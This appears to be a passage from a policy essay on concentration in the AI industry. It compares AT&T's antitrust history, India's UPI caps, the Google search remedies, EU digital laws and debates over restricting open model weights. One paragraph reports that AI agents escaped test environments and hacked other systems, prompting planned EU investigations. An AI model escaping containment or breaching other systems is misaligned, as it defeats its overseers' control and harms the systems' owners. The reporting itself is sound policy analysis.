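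The two episodes are hard to compare cleanly because they are almost thirty years apart and regulators had already begun to open Bell's network in the 1970s. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) also points out that governments often prefer rules about conduct because breakups can be enormously expensive. Still, the contrast between the episodes fits Teece's theory well. The 1956 decree gave other companies access to Bell's knowledge, and the breakup gave them access to its market. A startup with free model weights has the knowledge, but if it can reach customers only through an incumbent's app store or office software, it is in much the same position as a telephone maker in 1957.

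### India's open payment system

India opened the market for mobile payments from the start. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people pay each other even if they use different banks and apps. The bank-owned National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the system and sets its rules.

Two apps nonetheless handle most of the payments. In October 2026 PhonePe, which Walmart controls, handled 45.1 percent and Google Pay handled 31.9 percent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share had fallen from 85.1 to 77 percent in two years. Counting only these two apps, the concentration index is about 3,050, down from 3,670.

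In November 2020 NPCI announced that no app should handle more than 30 percent of payments. An app that reached the limit would have to stop signing up new users but could keep its existing ones. NPCI gave the large apps until the end of 2022, then extended the deadline twice, by two years each time. Business Standard reports that NPCI will probably extend the current deadline of December 31, 2026, too. Even a strict cap would leave the market concentrated, because two apps with exactly 30 percent each contribute 2 × 30² = 1,800 to the index, which is the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

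The latest delay to the cap is partly because shops pay no fee on ordinary UPI payments, so apps earn almost nothing from them. Google and Walmart can afford that, and they have other things to sell to their apps' users. A fee would give smaller apps some money to win customers, which would make the cap easier for NPCI to enforce. According to Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections* (2026), the fee is likely to come only after five state elections due before March. It might not help much, because if every app earned the same amount per payment, PhonePe would collect nine times as much as an app with 5 percent of the market.

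PhonePe probably has less power than its market share suggests. Its co-founder Rahul Chari says the apps are completely substitutable, and for most users that seems right. Someone who leaves PhonePe keeps the same bank account and can still pay the same people, whereas someone who left Facebook in 2012 could no longer reach their friends through it. Shops and users would find NPCI much harder to replace, because every UPI payment depends on its system. UPI therefore did more to make switching apps easy than to reduce the apps' market shares.

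### Google's payments for default search

People can change search engines just as easily, but Google has spent heavily so that few have a reason to. Evidence at its US trial showed that it paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, including Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results.

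The September 2025 remedies order bars Google for six years from signing exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI app Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) also required Google to disclose information about its search index, share some user data with competitors and supply them with search results and text ads. A technical committee helps to enforce the order. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome.

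The order bars Google from paying phone makers to carry Gemini but no competing assistant, and a chatbot company that wants to compete with Google Search could qualify for the shared data. The government had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

Google may still pay to be the default, as long as the contract isn't exclusive. Mehta worried that banning payments would hurt the companies that receive them. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its revenue from Google, so a ban could have destroyed one of the few browsers with an independent engine. In October 2026, state governments asked the D.C. Circuit to ban the payments, arguing that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). *The Google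 Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) makes a similar complaint about this case and another, in which a different judge declined to break up Google's advertising business. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants to suspend the data sharing until the appeal is over, but Mehta refused in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). In July the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In October they were still arguing in the lower court about what the existing order requires.

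Six years after the government sued, nobody can yet tell whether Google's data will help a competitor, and the Bell cases give some reason to doubt it. An AI company with Google's search data would know more, but Google could still outbid it for the default position on the iPhone.

### Which rules already apply to AI

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such remedies into general law. Its Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission designate very large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow certain rules even if the Commission hasn't proved that they broke competition law. Since March 2024, for example, gatekeepers have had to let users change default settings and take their data elsewhere. The Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

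The EU's Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI as a separate service, so it reaches AI mostly through the services it does list, such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. The Commission had already begun to investigate whether the act's rules should apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

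Ordinary competition law can work faster. Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to shut out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT starting in January 2026, while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change during an investigation. The order concerns access to customers, which Bell's competitors lacked in 1956.

Rules on portability are weaker. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data they have given a company, so a user can export old conversations with a chatbot. No law requires another company's assistant to be able to use them or to work equally well. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers leave and will forbid switching fees from January 2027, but it does not lower the cost of retesting an application on a different model.

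Hardly anything limits the ties between model makers and cloud companies. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described how Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic and OpenAI under deals that committed the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' clouds. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed barring cloud companies from owning model makers that compete with their customers. That would be the closest equivalent to the 1984 breakup of AT&T. But it could cut developers off from their richest investors, and Google might lose the efficiency of designing chips and models together.

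| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Opens large platforms to competitors | In force, but covers AI mainly through other services |
| Data Act (EU) | Makes it easier to leave a cloud | In force, with a ban on switching fees from January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Lets the Commission inspect and restrict models | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
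| Google search order (US) | Bans exclusive deals and requires data sharing | Under appeal |
| Separation of clouds and model makers | Prevents owners of compute from favoring their own models | Proposed |
| General ban on publishing powerful weights (US) | Keeps them with their developers | Under debate |

The AI Act lets a public body constrain AI providers, but unlike the other laws, it doesn't give competitors anything or make it easier for customers to replace a provider. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

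The act's strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below that threshold, while a training run of 10²⁶ would be ten times the threshold. Smaller open-source models are exempt from some paperwork.

The first serious test may come soon. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over models that companies use only internally than over models they sell.

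### The case for restricting some weights

The Commission can order a company to withdraw a hosted model from the European market, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. This is the main reason for treating the most capable open models more cautiously than closed ones.

Some open developers accept that reasoning. Z.ai, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 model Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, wrote safety guidelines with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a developer can't see how people use a model after publishing it. Someone can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it and then share the altered version. If the developer publishes a correction for a flaw, nobody has to install it. They conclude that developers should set a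 lower limit on dangerous capabilities for an open model than for a closed one.

Tse and colleagues also qualify the argument. They say the largest models need so much compute that mainly well-resourced attackers could run or modify them. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes humans more likely to lose control of AI. They list weakening a few dominant companies as a benefit of openness, though Z.ai gains from that too.

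Because publication is permanent, it can be worth waiting even when a model is probably safe. Suppose a year of free use is worth 10 to the public, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model would help someone do harm worth 300. Testing it for a year before release costs 10. If the tests catch every dangerous model, waiting prevents an expected harm of

0.05 × 300 = 15,

so it is worthwhile. If they miss half of the dangerous models, waiting prevents only 7.5, and the public would be better off with an immediate release. Waiting also achieves less if another developer is about to publish a similar model. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so a restriction in one country may buy months instead of years. Those months could still matter if hospitals and banks use them to repair their software.

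### What a ban would do to the concentration of power

The strongest argument against banning open models is that a ban would take the technology from everyone except those who already have the most of it. The activists Gladstein works with would lose the private alternative to hosted models.

A ban would also remove the substitutes that limit what closed developers can charge. On Vercel's gateway in August 2026, Anthropic received 64 percent of spending and open models 14 percent. If the open models disappeared and customers divided that 14 percent among the closed developers in proportion to their existing shares, Anthropic's share would become

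64 / 86 ≈ 74 percent.

Its contribution to the concentration index would rise from about 4,100 to 5,500. In reality, many customers would do less with AI rather than pay for a more expensive model, which would be a different kind of loss.

The United States has so far avoided general restrictions on open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify them or to rule them out. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, and the government abandoned the rule in May. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that year to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics warned that the bill could make downloading DeepSeek a crime, but it did not pass.

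The debate revived in 2026 as Chinese open models approached the best American ones. Gladstein accuses the top American AI companies and some officials of opposing open weights. This is too sweeping about the companies, since OpenAI signed the July letter defending open weights and Amodei objects only to open models with dangerous capabilities. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

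The effect of restricting open models depends on what the government bans. If it forbids American companies to publish weights, Meta and Nvidia would have to stop but Moonshot, a Chinese company, would not, so users would depend more on Chinese developers. If it instead forbids American companies to host Chinese models for customers, large companies could still run their own copies, but a small law firm that rents one from a host would lose access. To stop people from using weights they already have, officials would need to inspect private computers, which would give the state considerable new power.

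### When the public chooses less access

A law that restricts open models can still be democratic. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm will never download it, and they have as much right to a say in whether it is released as those who will. A legislature might therefore ban publishing a model that can design a deadly virus, much as the public in Seger and colleagues' example restricted a drug discovery tool.

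A law that restricts open models can also concentrate power, depending on whom it binds. Suppose it forbids everyone to publish a model but lets the developer keep using it and sell access to approved customers. The public is safer from outsiders misusing the weights, but the developer has a capability that the law denies to everyone else. A more even-handed law would set limits according to what a model can do and apply them to the developer's internal use as well. The developer might have to delete the dangerous capability or let independent inspectors see how it uses the model.

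A law that restricts open models should expire unless the legislature renews it. A model that seems dangerous now may be harmless two years later, once defenders have caught up or everyone has something better. Without an expiry date, the companies that benefit from the restriction can keep it in place just by preventing a vote on repeal.

### Making society harder to harm

Restrictions try to keep dangerous tools away from attackers, but a government can also make attacks less effective. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how soon those capabilities affect society. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions now.

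A hospital can become more resilient by fixing flaws in its software and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. These defenses work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none at all, and they don't require anyone to decide who may own an AI system.

Tse and colleagues include resilience among the factors that determine how dangerous a release is, so a country with better defenses could also safely allow the publication of more capable models. Open models can also help with defense, as Hugging Face found in July.

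But resilience takes time and money, and some threats may do harm before defenses are ready. A software company can send out a repair in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Restricting the weights may therefore be the only defense that is ready in time if a model would let many people make a new virus. The case for relying on repairs is much better when a model mostly finds ordinary software flaws, especially if defenders get it first.

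### Who writes the rules

Any of these laws can end up serving the companies it was meant to constrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. The 1956 decree against AT&T is an example. The attorney general asked AT&T which concessions it could make "with no real injury", and AT&T suggested licensing its patents. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's Bell Laboratories, lobbied against a breakup. As the talks progressed in early 1954, AT&T's shares rose about 11 percent more than the wider market's movements would have predicted. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

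Regulation could also benefit large AI companies because its cost burdens smaller competitors more. If a license to release a model costs $10 million in tests and lawyers, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on the license, while a startup with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. Setting lower requirements for small or less capable models, as the AI Act does with its threshold, reduces this problem.

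The companies that oppose restrictions on open models also have commercial interests. Gladstein notes that Nvidia, whose chips run most open models, has acquired Hugging Face, where most people download them. A law that protects open weights would therefore also protect Nvidia. Legislators could protect open models and still require Nvidia to treat competing chips fairly on Hugging Face.

Officials can abuse these powers too. An agency that must approve every release could delay approval for a company that criticizes the president or speed it up for one that donates to the ruling party. The June 2026 order against Fable showed how quickly the US executive can take a model away from everyone and then choose who gets it back first. Published criteria and fixed deadlines would make favoritism easier to prove, and a company or its customers could then challenge a decision in court.

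Pressure from powerful institutions does not always prevent a breakup, either. In the second case against AT&T, the Defense Department again objected to a breakup, and the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement. But William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, promised to litigate it "to the eyeballs". AT&T's directors authorized negotiations before the end of 1981, and in January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies.
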